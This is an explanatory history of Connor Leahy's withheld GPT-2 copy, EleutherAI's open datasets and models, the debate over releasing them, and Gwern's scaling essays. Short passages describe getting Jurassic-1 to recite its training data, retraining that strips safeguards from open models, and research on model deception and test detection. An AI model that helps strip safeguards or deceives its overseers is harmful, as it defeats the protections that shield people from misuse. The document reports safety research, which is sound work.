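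The most damaging comparison is with the smallest GPT-2, which did better on all three tests even though Leahy's model had about 13 times as many parameters. Leahy's model also did worse than the older record holders, but that matters less because those systems could train on text similar to the test text and GPT-2 could not.

Leahy accepted the result. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the small one OpenAI had released in February, though he thought someone might save computing time by starting from it. He believed he had found the faults and that they were easy to fix. He was less hopeful in his notes to the published code, *GPT2*, where he wrote that he could not reproduce the original's full performance, had found no bug that would explain the gap, and didn't know the cause.

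### Two conversations

OpenAI contacted Leahy almost immediately, before anyone had established how weak the copy was. He talked for about an hour with Jack Clark, who worked on policy there, and with Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, the GPT-2 paper's first two authors. By his account, they did not accuse him of anything. He learned that OpenAI had debated the decision to withhold the full GPT-2 much more than its announcement suggested, and Clark told him about possible misuse of the model and a little about how governments and intelligence agencies work. Leahy was grateful for the conversation but still not convinced that he should withhold his copy.

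He then talked to Buck Shlegeris, who worked at MIRI, and the conversation changed his decision. The argument he took from it was mainly about future systems rather than GPT-2. Sooner or later someone will build a system that really is dangerous, and developers will then need to be used to waiting when a colleague raises a safety concern. That habit takes time to form, so they should practise it early and not punish people whose concerns turn out to be mistaken. If researchers fear ridicule for delaying a release, they will cut safety checks to keep up with one another.

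Leahy could accept this argument and still believe that releasing GPT-2 would do little harm, which was his main objection to OpenAI's policy. OpenAI had made one of the field's first attempts to withhold a model for safety reasons, and a student who released a copy anyway would teach everyone that such attempts were pointless.

People discussing the case online also brought up a statistical reason for restraint, known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five groups can each release a dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If each acts on its own judgement, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Five is a realistic number, since by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though no full-size version was yet public.

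On 13 June, Leahy announced in a post called *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that he would not release the model. He still stood by most of what he had written a week earlier.

One skeptical commenter pointed out that withholding a model weaker than one already in circulation was purely symbolic, and Leahy agreed. The same commenter suspected that Leahy had chosen the best-looking way to end an embarrassing failure, influenced partly by attention from important people. Another replied that Leahy had spent an hour with OpenAI, where the important people were, without changing his mind. That is a fair point, but Leahy got the bad figures and talked with Shlegeris within the same week, so outsiders cannot fully separate their effects. Leahy maintained that the model's strength made no difference to his updated argument.

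### The Brown students' copy

That August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, trained a full-size copy of GPT-2 and did release it. *OpenGPT-2* reported perplexities similar to OpenAI's on most datasets. Neither student had experience of language modelling, though two Brown faculty members were co-authors. Google supplied the computing, worth about $50,000, through the programme that had helped Leahy.

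They succeeded where Leahy had failed, most likely because they relied more on existing work. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and left its training settings nearly unchanged. They also prepared the training text more carefully, removing Wikipedia, because several of the standard tests draw on it, and deleting near-duplicate documents.

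The students reached the opposite conclusion from Leahy's. They reasoned that if two beginners could copy GPT-2, many others could too, so withholding it protected nobody. They added that such models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so publishing one would help people detect it. Some researchers told MIT Technology Review that the copies had made OpenAI's caution moot. But Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a group to which OpenAI belonged, called the gradual release of GPT-2 "a useful experiment". In November OpenAI released the full model, as the last step of its original plan.

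The Brown copy brought its makers lasting recognition, mostly for the dataset they built to train it. They had recreated OpenAI's unpublished collection of web pages and put the result online as OpenWebText. In 2023 people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). By then both men were doing doctorates, Gokaslan at Cornell and Cohen at the University of Texas at Austin. Six years after the copy appeared, Brown's alumni magazine was still telling its story, in a profile titled *AI's Robin Hood* (Brook, 2025).

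### Why people talked to Leahy

The Brown students had tried several times, without success, to reach Radford and his co-authors with questions about the model and its evaluation. Leahy got an hour with Radford even though his copy was much worse than theirs, so skill doesn't explain why he got a hearing and they didn't.

The obvious difference between Leahy and the two students is that he had announced a date. OpenAI had a practical reason to talk to someone who might soon upset its plan, but no equally pressing reason to help the students with technical details. Similarly, one commenter in the online discussion guessed that Shlegeris would not have talked to Leahy without the public announcement, and later added that Shlegeris had confirmed this. Another participant thought Leahy should have emailed OpenAI privately first and gone public only if it didn't answer. That would have been more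 courteous, but on this evidence Leahy would have missed his talk with Shlegeris, which was the conversation that mattered.

Leahy's competence did matter, though, because a threat has to be believable. He had published working code, sample texts and two smaller models, one of them slightly larger than anything OpenAI had released by then. A stranger who merely claimed to have a copy of GPT-2 would have been easy to ignore. Leahy did not need to show mastery, only to make people think he might have copied the model, which they did for about a week.

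The same project would probably get no reply from anyone today, because training a model of GPT-2's size has become much easier. In 2019 very few students could do it at all, whatever the model's quality. By 2024 training a model in GPT-2's class from scratch cost around $20, as Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later*. Wei (2025) then wrote a tutorial for Google on how to do it, *Train a GPT2 model with JAX on TPU for free*.

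Leahy's openness to correction explains how the conversations went more than why they began. He had set a deadline more than three weeks away, invited criticism in his first paragraph, and replied at length to commenters who were mostly rude. People are more willing to spend an hour explaining themselves when they expect to be heard. Once the errors came out, he listed them publicly, with figures that made him look bad, which gave researchers a reason to believe him next time. OpenAI's later report on the affair, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), thanks him, Gokaslan and Cohen for feedback, so the two from Brown were eventually heard too.

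The person who persuaded Leahy came from MIRI and used only an argument, which is odd given MIRI's difficulties with machine learning researchers. Three people from OpenAI who knew far more about the model had failed to persuade him. But Leahy was unusually receptive. His first essay had already linked to several posts on LessWrong, the forum where MIRI's ideas circulate, and he had publicly asked people to change his mind.

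By his own account, Leahy worked in the computer lab from a design that OpenAI had published, and his copy never matched the original. His Wikipedia article has a more impressive version, in which he "reverse-engineered GPT-2 in his dormitory room". He kept his free access to Google's computers, which EleutherAI used the following year.

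## EleutherAI's open models and tools

In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI published neither the model nor its training text, but it sold access through an online service and gave Microsoft an exclusive licence. Leahy had decided a year earlier not to release his own weak copy of GPT-2. He now suggested in a chat group for machine learning enthusiasts that someone should copy GPT-3. He meant it as "something of a joke", according to VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3*. Another member replied "this but unironically", as EleutherAI recalled on its first anniversary. That July, Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened their own server on Discord, a chat service popular with video game players. They soon named it EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty.

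Anyone could join the server, read the discussions and offer to help. Most early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields, according to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), a paper by members. "Self-taught" fits some of them better than others. Laurence Golding was a web developer and Eric Hallahan an undergraduate, but Jason Phang was doing a doctorate at New York University. Stella Biderman, who later led the group, described herself as a mathematician and AI researcher.

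The group had one scarce resource, Leahy's free access to Google's TPU chips, which he still had from the GPT-2 project. The software for training large models on them was obscure and badly documented, and Black welcomed Gwern to "the tensorflow mesh wastelands" when he visited.

### The Pile

OpenAI had given few details of GPT-3's training text, so EleutherAI assembled its own and published it on New Year's Day 2021. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes 825 gibibytes (about 886 gigabytes) of mostly English text from 22 sources, 14 of them new datasets. The table shows the total share for each type of source.

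| Type of text | Share | Largest sources |
|---|---|---|
| Academic, legal and patent writing | 36.9% | PubMed Central (medical papers), arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing papers), US court opinions |
| Web pages | 34.8% | Common Crawl, pages linked from Reddit, Stack Exchange |
| Books | 15.0% | Books3, Project Gutenberg |
| Program code, mathematics and email | 9.0% | GitHub |
| Dialogue | 4.4% | Film and television subtitles |

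These shares count repeated text. A full pass through the Pile includes many of the better sources more than once, and English Wikipedia three times, which brings the total to 1,254 gibibytes. The pages linked from Reddit came from an enlarged version of OpenWebText, the dataset the two Brown students had built for their own copy of GPT-2.

Most large models of the time learned mainly from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages of very mixed quality. Gao and colleagues trained models of about GPT-2's size on the Pile and on two versions of Common Crawl. The Pile model was better at predicting text from all 22 of the Pile's sources. This was partly to be expected, since only that model had trained on those sources, but it also did better on separate tests.

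To compare models fairly, Gao and colleagues needed a measure other than perplexity. Language models cut text into pieces called tokens, which can be whole words or fragments. A model that uses longer tokens makes fewer predictions, but each one is harder, so perplexities per token are not comparable between models that cut text differently. The number of bytes a text takes up on disk is the same for every model. Gao and colleagues therefore used

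bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × average error per token ÷ ln 2.

GPT-2's tokenizer splits the Pile into 0.293 tokens per byte. If the model's average error per token were 2.5, its score would be 0.293 × 2.5 ÷ 0.693, or 1.06 bits per byte. A model with half as many tokens and twice the error on each would get the same score.

Companies with far larger budgets used the Pile. According to *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), Meta used it for its model OPT, and Microsoft and Nvidia used it for the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG. Biderman and colleagues identified the developer of the model Jurassic-1 as another user by getting the model to recite its training data, and the developer then confirmed this privately.

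The Pile also had a legal weakness. Books3, about 12% of the text, came from a private file-sharing site. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum on AI, Biderman asked above all for clarity about copyright and AI training. In June 2025 EleutherAI announced the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text.

### GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B

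EleutherAI trained two GPT-Neo models on the TPUs, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. Members thought of them as practice for something bigger and left them on hard drives for months. When they released the models on 21 March 2021, the response surprised them. By that July, people had downloaded the models more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and WIRED had written about them. Researchers could now inspect a fairly large GPT-style model, retrain it and search its training text, none of which OpenAI allowed with GPT-3. The company Anlatan used EleutherAI's models in NovelAI, a story-writing product.

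In June 2021 Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki released GPT-J-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters that performed about as well as the GPT-3 model of similar size. Wang had written new training code for it, and other developers copied the model's unusual design.

Each layer of a Transformer makes two calculations. "Attention" lets each position in the text draw on earlier ones, and a "feed-forward" step then processes each position separately. If x is the layer's input, the usual order, leaving out some rescaling, is

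y = x + Attention(x), then output = y + FeedForward(y).

The feed-forward step has to wait for y. GPT-J instead used

output = x + Attention(x) + FeedForward(x),

which lets the chips do both calculations at once and combine the results in a single exchange of data. Training ran about 15% faster, with similar errors in early tests. Google then used the same arrangement in PaLM, a far larger model, as Biderman and colleagues note.

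GPT-J's training text, the Pile, was public, so researchers could also run experiments that were impossible with GPT-3, whose training text was secret. Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues counted how often particular sums appeared in the Pile and found that GPT-J did much better on the common ones. This suggests that the model was partly reproducing memorized answers rather than calculating them.

EleutherAI's largest model needed more hardware than Google had lent it. CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computing power, offered free graphics processors. In return, EleutherAI would publish the model, try to make a smaller version that was cheaper to run, and thank CoreWeave "very loudly". A global chip shortage delayed the work. The training run crashed more than once because members forgot to move saved files before the disk filled up.

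*GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes the result, a model of 20 billion parameters trained on 96 processors for 76 days. When EleutherAI released it on 9 February 2022, it was the largest language model of its kind that anyone could download. On LAMBADA, the last-word test on which Leahy's GPT-2 copy had done badly, it chose the right word 72% of the time, against 75% for the best GPT-3 model. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, it scored 26% against the GPT-3 model's 41%. It beat a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta on 22 of 32 tests and lost on four.

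EleutherAI's engineering took real skill but relied partly on other people's work. Its training code built on Megatron, which Nvidia had published, as did the code for Meta's OPT and several other rivals, according to *Drivers of large language model diffusion*. EleutherAI published its version too, and *Levanter* (Hall, Zhou and Liang, 2023), an announcement from Stanford, singled it out among the many codebases derived from Megatron. Biderman told the Senate forum that no American university had yet trained a language model of 20 billion parameters.

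### The Evaluation Harness and Pythia

EleutherAI learned from testing these models how easily a benchmark score can mislead. MMLU, a common test, has multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D. A tester can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the letters or to the full answers. In EleutherAI's trials, using the full answers raised the score about as much as moving from a 6.7-billion-parameter model to a 175-billion-parameter one. Two teams using different methods could honestly test the same model and get very different scores.

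The Language Model Evaluation Harness, which EleutherAI published in 2021, reduces this problem. The program runs a large set of tests on many different models in a fixed way, so anyone who doubts a score can rerun the test. Gao is the first of its 17 authors, and Niklas Muennighoff, the business graduate who later created MTEB, is another. EleutherAI now calls it the standard tool for measuring open models. Whether or not it is the standard, a tool like this gives its makers unusual influence, because researchers have to use it to compare their work with other people's.

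EleutherAI released Pythia in December 2022 to help researchers study how models learn. It consists of 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained one model of each size on the Pile and another on a version with near-duplicate documents removed. Models trained on the same version read the same text in the same order. EleutherAI saved each model at 154 points during training, so researchers could download 2,464 snapshots and find out exactly what text each had read. Some of Meta's OPT models came with only two snapshots.

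Biderman and colleagues used the collection to study three problems. They first tested whether a passage's position in the training order affects how likely a model is to memorise it. It made no difference, so a developer probably can't protect private text by moving it to the start or end of training. Next they went back to earlier snapshots of the models and repeated the last 7% or 21% of training with mostly feminine pronouns in the text, which reduced gender bias on a test. Finally, they tested for a link between how often facts appear in the training text and how well a model answers questions about them. In models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, the link appeared only after about 45% of training, and smaller models largely lacked it.

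Within a week of Pythia's release, two papers had cited it and a dozen people had written to say how pleased they were. Outside researchers later used it for quite different work, such as *Hidden Holes* (2024), on the topology of language models. EleutherAI had earlier offered snapshots of GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked, but nearly a year later nobody had made a serious request. Even running the finished model took expensive graphics cards. Pythia's smaller models ran on ordinary machines, and researchers could download its snapshots without asking.

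### Who did the work

Leahy is the founder whom outsiders most often associate with EleutherAI, but he did little of the credited technical work.

| Release | First-named authors | Leahy's credit |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Gao, Biderman, Black | Twelfth of 12 authors |
| GPT-Neo | Black, Gao, Phil Wang | Fourth of five authors |
| GPT-J-6B | Ben Wang, Komatsuzaki | None |
| Evaluation Harness | Gao, Jonathan Tow, Biderman | None |
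| GPT-NeoX-20B | Black, Biderman, Hallahan | Discussion of alignment |
| Pythia | Biderman, Hailey Schoelkopf, Quentin Anthony | None |

The GPT-NeoX-20B paper has the most precise credits. It lists Black as lead developer and Biderman as lead scientist and project manager. It credits Leahy only as one of four people who wrote about what the model meant for alignment, though he is also one of 16 people who wrote the training code.

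Some of his contributions don't appear in author lists. He had the original idea, and the first models depended on his access to Google's chips. He also spoke for the group when VentureBeat wrote the first mainstream article about it. EleutherAI might not have existed without him, but other people did the engineering that a researcher might have admired in GPT-J or Pythia.

### From volunteers to an institute

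Established researchers began to treat the group as colleagues. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Evan Hubinger of MIRI commented on drafts of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper. Biderman and Tow joined BigScience, a large international project that built the open model BLOOM, and met future collaborators there, including Schoelkopf and the machine learning researcher Colin Raffel. The Pythia paper, which had authors with posts at Yale, Cambridge and Amsterdam, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences.

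Members also got jobs, and their departures nearly ended the group. EleutherAI had been teaching volunteers "skills that pay hundreds of thousands of dollars per year" and then asking them to work for free. Wang and Gao went to OpenAI, Gao to work on alignment. Stability AI hired most of the people who had worked on image generation, and Leahy and Black left to run Conjecture. By mid-2022, those who remained sometimes wondered whether EleutherAI was over.

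Biderman had offers from companies too, but spent that summer planning a nonprofit institute, which EleutherAI announced in early 2023. She ran it with Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit, and the board included Leahy and Raffel. More than 20 regular contributors could now do research full-time. According to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*, the money came from Stability AI, Hugging Face, CoreWeave, the cloud company Lambda, the design company Canva, and Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub. Several backers had a commercial interest in open models, so their support is weaker evidence of scientific respect than the conference papers.

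EleutherAI also won time on the US government's largest supercomputer, together with the Canadian institute Mila and the German nonprofit LAION. EleutherAI members taught staff at Oak Ridge National Laboratory how to train language models.

As of November 2026, the institute has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers. It reports more than 200 papers and 100 million downloads of its models. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use the models, because one automated program can download the same model thousands of times. The papers, the use of its code in other people's projects, and the companies that trained on the Pile are better evidence.

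### Whether the warning travelled with the tools

EleutherAI was open about its fears. On its first anniversary, it called alignment one of the most important problems of our lifetime, if not the most important, and said this concern was central to its motivation. One visitor was unnerved that people there chatted as happily about AGI taking the Earth apart as they did about practical projects.

Some members became concerned about AI risk through EleutherAI. Purohit had joined because he couldn't get access to GPT-3 and wondered how a Discord server could copy it. In 2021 he wrote that the group's interest in alignment had led him to focus on AI safety "for the first time in my life", and that he had realised how dangerous a superhuman intelligence would be. He later became the institute's head of engineering. The server also hosted reading groups on alignment and interpretability, the study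 of what the internal parts of a neural network compute.

Others gave different reasons for being there. Horace He, who worked on AI software, thought the people who stayed had "nothing in common but an interest in pushing AI research forward". Golding had been bored. Wes Brown, an engineer who worked on NovelAI, came looking for AI storytellers and believed in open models. None of them mentioned the possibility that AI might cause extinction, even to deny it, but they still worked on the group's projects.

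The warning did appear in an appendix to the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, which sets out ways to use language models in alignment research, such as looking inside them for deceptive algorithms. The appendix cites forum posts by Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, both of MIRI, while the rest of the paper cites the mainstream literature on language models. The paper was presented at a workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, where MIRI's ideas probably seldom came up. But researchers could use EleutherAI's models without reading the appendix. *Hidden Holes*, for instance, introduces Pythia by its sizes, training data and tools for analysis.

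As EleutherAI gained influence, its public case for safety also became less about extinction. In her Senate statement, Biderman called AI safety "a real and pressing issue" but did not mention extinction. She discussed reliability, bias, transparency and companies' ineffective safety filters, and argued for openness and public funding for computing. Leahy, by contrast, used his position to recruit. The Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI* presented him as EleutherAI's founder, and he urged young researchers to work on interpretability and safety, which he called a "massive orchard" of low-hanging fruit.

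The carry-over is clearest in the institute's own research, where safety is one of three areas of work in 2026, along with open-source AI and the science of how models learn. Its researchers study deception, flattery of users and whether models can detect that they are being tested. It also runs a programme on safer training of open models with FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. Members who joined to build models helped create an institute where others are now paid to study the dangers of such models.

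### The argument over release

People worried about AI had objected to the project from the start. They feared that open models would help more developers build powerful systems, leaving less time to solve alignment. Open models could also help people produce propaganda or cause worse harm, and nobody can recall a model's parameters once others have copied them.

EleutherAI answered in a blog post. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* gives three reasons:

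1. Some safety research, especially interpretability, requires direct access to large models. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so a similar model would not end the world either. Researchers should study such models before truly dangerous ones arrive.
2. OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage by publishing its paper on GPT-3. "The only secret was that it was possible." Well-funded groups could now build their own, and if unpaid volunteers with donated computing could do it, almost anyone could.
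3. Keeping language models scarce wouldn't stop disinformation, because troll farms were already cheap. Society needed to study the attacks and develop defences.

The first reason has held up fairly well. Besides the work on arithmetic, researchers used open models to measure how much training text a model memorises and to find where it stores facts. Much of this work examined present-day faults rather than loss of control, but interpretability is useful for studying both. The lack of requests for GPT-NeoX-20B's snapshots suggests that EleutherAI misjudged which models researchers needed, since the smaller, carefully matched Pythia models were more useful for studying training.

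Outside research also supports the claim about the secret. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* concluded that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build something like GPT-3, but hadn't realised how useful it would be. By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B was only in a three-way tie for sixth among the largest open models, and the largest matched GPT-3. However, EleutherAI had contributed to some of the larger models. Meta trained OPT partly on the Pile, EleutherAI members worked on BLOOM, and BLOOM's creators modelled their training data on the Pile.

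Black and colleagues added that the release would mainly help people with little money, because the leading companies already had better models. That was probably true of the model, but less true of EleutherAI's work as a whole. Google used GPT-J's faster layer design in PaLM, and Microsoft and Nvidia trained a 530-billion-parameter model on the Pile. Nobody can say how much time this saved them, and companies of that size could have managed without it. But the objectors were right that the leading companies would get some of the benefit.

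None of the three reasons addresses Buck Shlegeris's argument for practising restraint early, which had changed Leahy's mind in 2019 and applies whether or not GPT-3 was dangerous. EleutherAI did accept a limit in principle, writing that it would not release a model with, for example, a quadrillion parameters. That is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, so it is too large to help a developer decide what to do with a model ten times GPT-3's size. Black and colleagues were more careful in 2022, stressing that their case depended on the circumstances of this release.

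EleutherAI's researchers later took the objection about misuse more seriously. In 2021 the group thought much of the alarm about language models resembled "security theatre". *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, starts from the premise that open models carry special risks because anyone can alter them. Developers usually make a model safe after its main training, by teaching it to refuse or by suppressing what it knows. An attacker can often undo this with a few hundred steps of further training.

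O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training text. Their test case was biology that could bear on weapons, and they measured the model's knowledge of it with harmless but related exam questions. Their filter flags documents that contain at least two listed terms, such as "pathogen". A small language model can then judge whether a flagged document really concerns the unwanted subject. The strictest version skips this check and removes every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. Even with the check, filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

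They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters, with the same architecture as one of the Pythia models, on filtered and unfiltered text. The models trained on filtered text did poorly on the biology questions but showed no loss of general ability. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant biology, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand.

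This work is a substantial answer to the objection, and it came from people who favour open models. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding a second safeguard helped with this, but no combination they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the missing documents.

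## Gwern's scaling essays and forecasts

EleutherAI set out to copy GPT-3 when many researchers saw little value in the model. Gwern Branwen, who was living on about $12,000 a year and had never trained a model near that size, wrote one of the fullest public explanations of why GPT-3 mattered, *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He began the essay soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and added to it for months.

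### The argument from GPT-3

GPT-3 had about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 but much the same design. Although nobody had designed it to do so, it could pick up a new task, such as unscrambling anagrams or translating, from a few examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. Researchers call this ability meta-learning, or learning to learn, and Gwern thought it mattered more than any facts GPT-3 had absorbed.

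He also thought the improvement was predictable. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published formulas, called scaling laws, for how a language model's error falls as it grows. For a model with *N* parameters and enough training text, the law is

L(N) = (Nc / N)^0.076,

where L is the average error per token and Nc is a constant, about 88,000 billion. With sizes in billions of parameters, it predicts

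GPT-2: (88,000 / 1.5)^0.076 = 2.30

GPT-3: (88,000 / 175)^0.076 = 1.60.

That is a 30% cut, equivalent in perplexity to the model choosing among five equally likely tokens instead of ten. Further gains require many more parameters. Doubling them lowers the error by only 5%, and halving the error takes about 9,000 times as many.

Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's error, from about 3.3 to 1.73. This looks like a slip, because he seems to have calculated the first figure with base-2 logarithms, while the formula behind the second uses natural logarithms. With natural logarithms for both, the error fell by about a quarter, while the perplexity nearly halved.

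The slip doesn't damage Gwern's argument, which depended on the curve staying straight. Before GPT-3, he had expected it to bend, and thought that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify making models any bigger. GPT-3 passed that size with no sign of a bend.

To explain why better prediction of text should lead to something like intelligence, Gwern described what a model has to learn at each stage. He expressed the model's error in bits per character, using illustrative figures and starting from a model that guesses at random.

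| Error (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| 5 | How common each letter is, and how often a space comes |
| 3–4 | Spelling, plurals and punctuation |
| Under 3 | Which words appear near each other, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| 2 | Enough grammar and fact to write that Jefferson was president after Washington |
| 1–2 | How to sound human for a few sentences |
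| About 0.7 | To predict text as well as a person does |

The errors that remain near the end of training are rare but hard to remove. Always getting "he" and "she" right, instead of guessing, lowers a model's error by less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering that someone in a story died ten sentences ago lowers it by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. To make these last small improvements, a model has to keep track of people, causes and physical facts. Gwern concluded that most of what people call intelligence lies in these improvements, and that training must eventually produce it if the error keeps falling.

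A network could instead reduce its prediction error by memorising. Gwern thought networks do this at first because they are "lazy". Storing thousands of sums may take no more room than storing a general method of addition. But the internet contains far too many sums to store, so with enough data the general method takes less room. GPT-J did better on sums that were common in the Pile, so it had apparently not learned the general method.

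The scaling hypothesis is that general intelligence will come from simple networks made large enough and trained on enough varied data. Gwern called the argument about prediction "logically impeccable" but didn't think it was enough to establish the hypothesis. He said it had always felt like a magic trick, since computer science is full of methods that would produce intelligence on an impossibly large computer. There might not have been enough text in the world, or the models might have kept absorbing facts without learning to reason. GPT-3's results persuaded him that neither problem had stopped progress so far.

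### Why most researchers were unimpressed

Two years after people on Twitter dismissed GPT-3 for its benchmark scores, Gwern wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that they had been expressing the consensus. In the post *2024 AI reflections*, an enthusiast describes how members of some online groups spent more than two years wondering "why does no one care about this but us".

The sceptics reasonably objected to the cost. By the estimate Gwern used, GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train, more than any ordinary university group could spend on one experiment. Gwern replied that this was cheap compared with other science. He estimated that models with trillions of parameters would need thousands of graphics processors and perhaps $10 million to $100 million, while physicists were asking for $24 billion for their next collider.

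On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Gwern blamed two mistakes. Researchers had overlooked earlier results on scaling, especially a 2017 paper from the Chinese company Baidu. They also believed that progress came more from clever algorithms than from computing power, partly because published papers leave out the trial and error behind a discovery. Gwern had believed this too. In the mid-2000s he read the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who argued that AI would arrive once computers were powerful enough, and he found the idea ludicrous. He changed his mind over years of reading papers in which the networks and datasets kept growing.

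One of Gwern's examples shows how an idea can look bad when it only lacks computing power. Around 1981, Peter Norvig, then a graduate student and later a director of research at Google, heard Geoffrey Hinton speak and built a neural network. He ran it overnight and for another day, got nowhere, and went back to other methods. Gwern estimates that a graphics processor from 2020 could do the same calculation in about a millisecond.

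### What he concluded about risk

Researchers who said there was nothing to worry about from AI had not foreseen GPT-3, and few of them revised their views afterwards. Gwern called their comments on AI risk "meaningless" because they would say the same things whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true, so their reassurance was not evidence either way. He compared it with a 1940 Scientific American article about the atomic bomb, titled "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen".

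Some evidence supports this. In 2021, professional forecasters predicted that the best AI system in June 2022 would score about 13% on a set of hard mathematics problems, but it scored 50%. Jacob Steinhardt, the machine learning researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI's papers, had expected even slower progress than the forecasters had. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked when surveyed machine learning experts expected specific milestones and found no consistent bias in their dates. Those forecasts contained some information, so "meaningless" is too strong.

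A later appendix to the essay discusses the hope that developers could build AI as a tool with no goals. Gwern thought such AI was unlikely to stay that way. Human writing is full of people making plans, so a model that learns to imitate it also learns to plan when prompted. If developers then connect the model to a browser or a robot, it can act on the plan.

Gwern doubted that removing such writing from the training text would help. It is often easier to predict a thing by treating it as if it had a goal. Anyone with a map can predict even a river's course by assuming it "wants" to get downhill. A model trained only on physical data might therefore pick up the idea of a goal anyway, though Gwern offered this last step as speculation, without experimental evidence.

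### Chinchilla and the state of scaling in 2026

In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. They trained more than 400 models and fitted a new law to the results:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28,

where *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The first term is error that no model can remove. The second comes from having too few parameters and the third from having too little text. DeepMind's largest model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which gives

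1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993.

Most of the avoidable error came from the shortage of text. DeepMind then spent about the same computing power on Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of the parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens:

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936.

Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and training text should grow together, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3.

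This did not refute the scaling hypothesis, since more computing power still reduced error. But the earlier papers had wrongly advised developers to use most of their extra computing power to make models larger, and the parameter counts used throughout Gwern's essay became a poor guide to a model's ability. Within a few months he had adjusted, predicting that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, would be the largest model of its kind.

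By the end of 2024 some reporters were writing that scaling had hit a wall. Jack Clark, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, agreed that larger models were gaining less on hard tests than their predecessors had. But in a passage that Willison (2024) quoted, he argued that scaling was continuing, because companies had learned to use computing power after training by letting a model work longer on each problem. *The scaling hypothesis: evidence for and against*, a set of notes on developments up to 2026, accordingly restates the hypothesis as a claim about computing power that developers use effectively.

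The newer version of the scaling hypothesis fits the evidence but is harder to refute, because a disappointing result can always be blamed on poor use of computing power. The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, had already found a related problem in the older version. They argue that although the claim that error falls along a definite curve can be tested, the claim that new abilities will emerge as it falls can't be proven false unless someone specifies which abilities and when.

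The usual way to connect the two, which *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes, is to fit an S-shaped curve. In a simplified version, a model with error L gets this share of a test's questions right:

1 / (1 + e^(10(L − L₀))),

where L₀ is the error at which it gets half of them. Take one invented test with L₀ at 2.0 and another with L₀ at 1.2. As the error falls from GPT-2's 2.30 to GPT-3's 1.60, the score on the first jumps from 5% to 98%. On the second it rises from almost nothing to 2%. Someone who knew the error of every future model still couldn't say which test was about to fall without knowing L₀, and that is hard to estimate before models start to succeed.

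In 2020, Gwern said he didn't know what larger models would be able to do, and that as far as he knew, nobody else did either. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* says that averaging a model's errors discards information about which tokens it gets wrong, and tries to predict test scores from the errors on individual tokens instead.

### Datasets, prompts and tokens

Gwern had been experimenting with neural networks at home for years before the essay. On his website he says he is best known for, among other things, his writing on scaling and on networks that generate poetry and anime. Machine learning researchers first had a practical reason to use his work when he published a series of datasets of anime illustrations from the fan site Danbooru, where users tag each picture. The 2021 edition had nearly 5 million images. Researchers used the datasets to train programs that colour line drawings or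 generate faces, and they didn't need to know what he thought about AI risk to do so.

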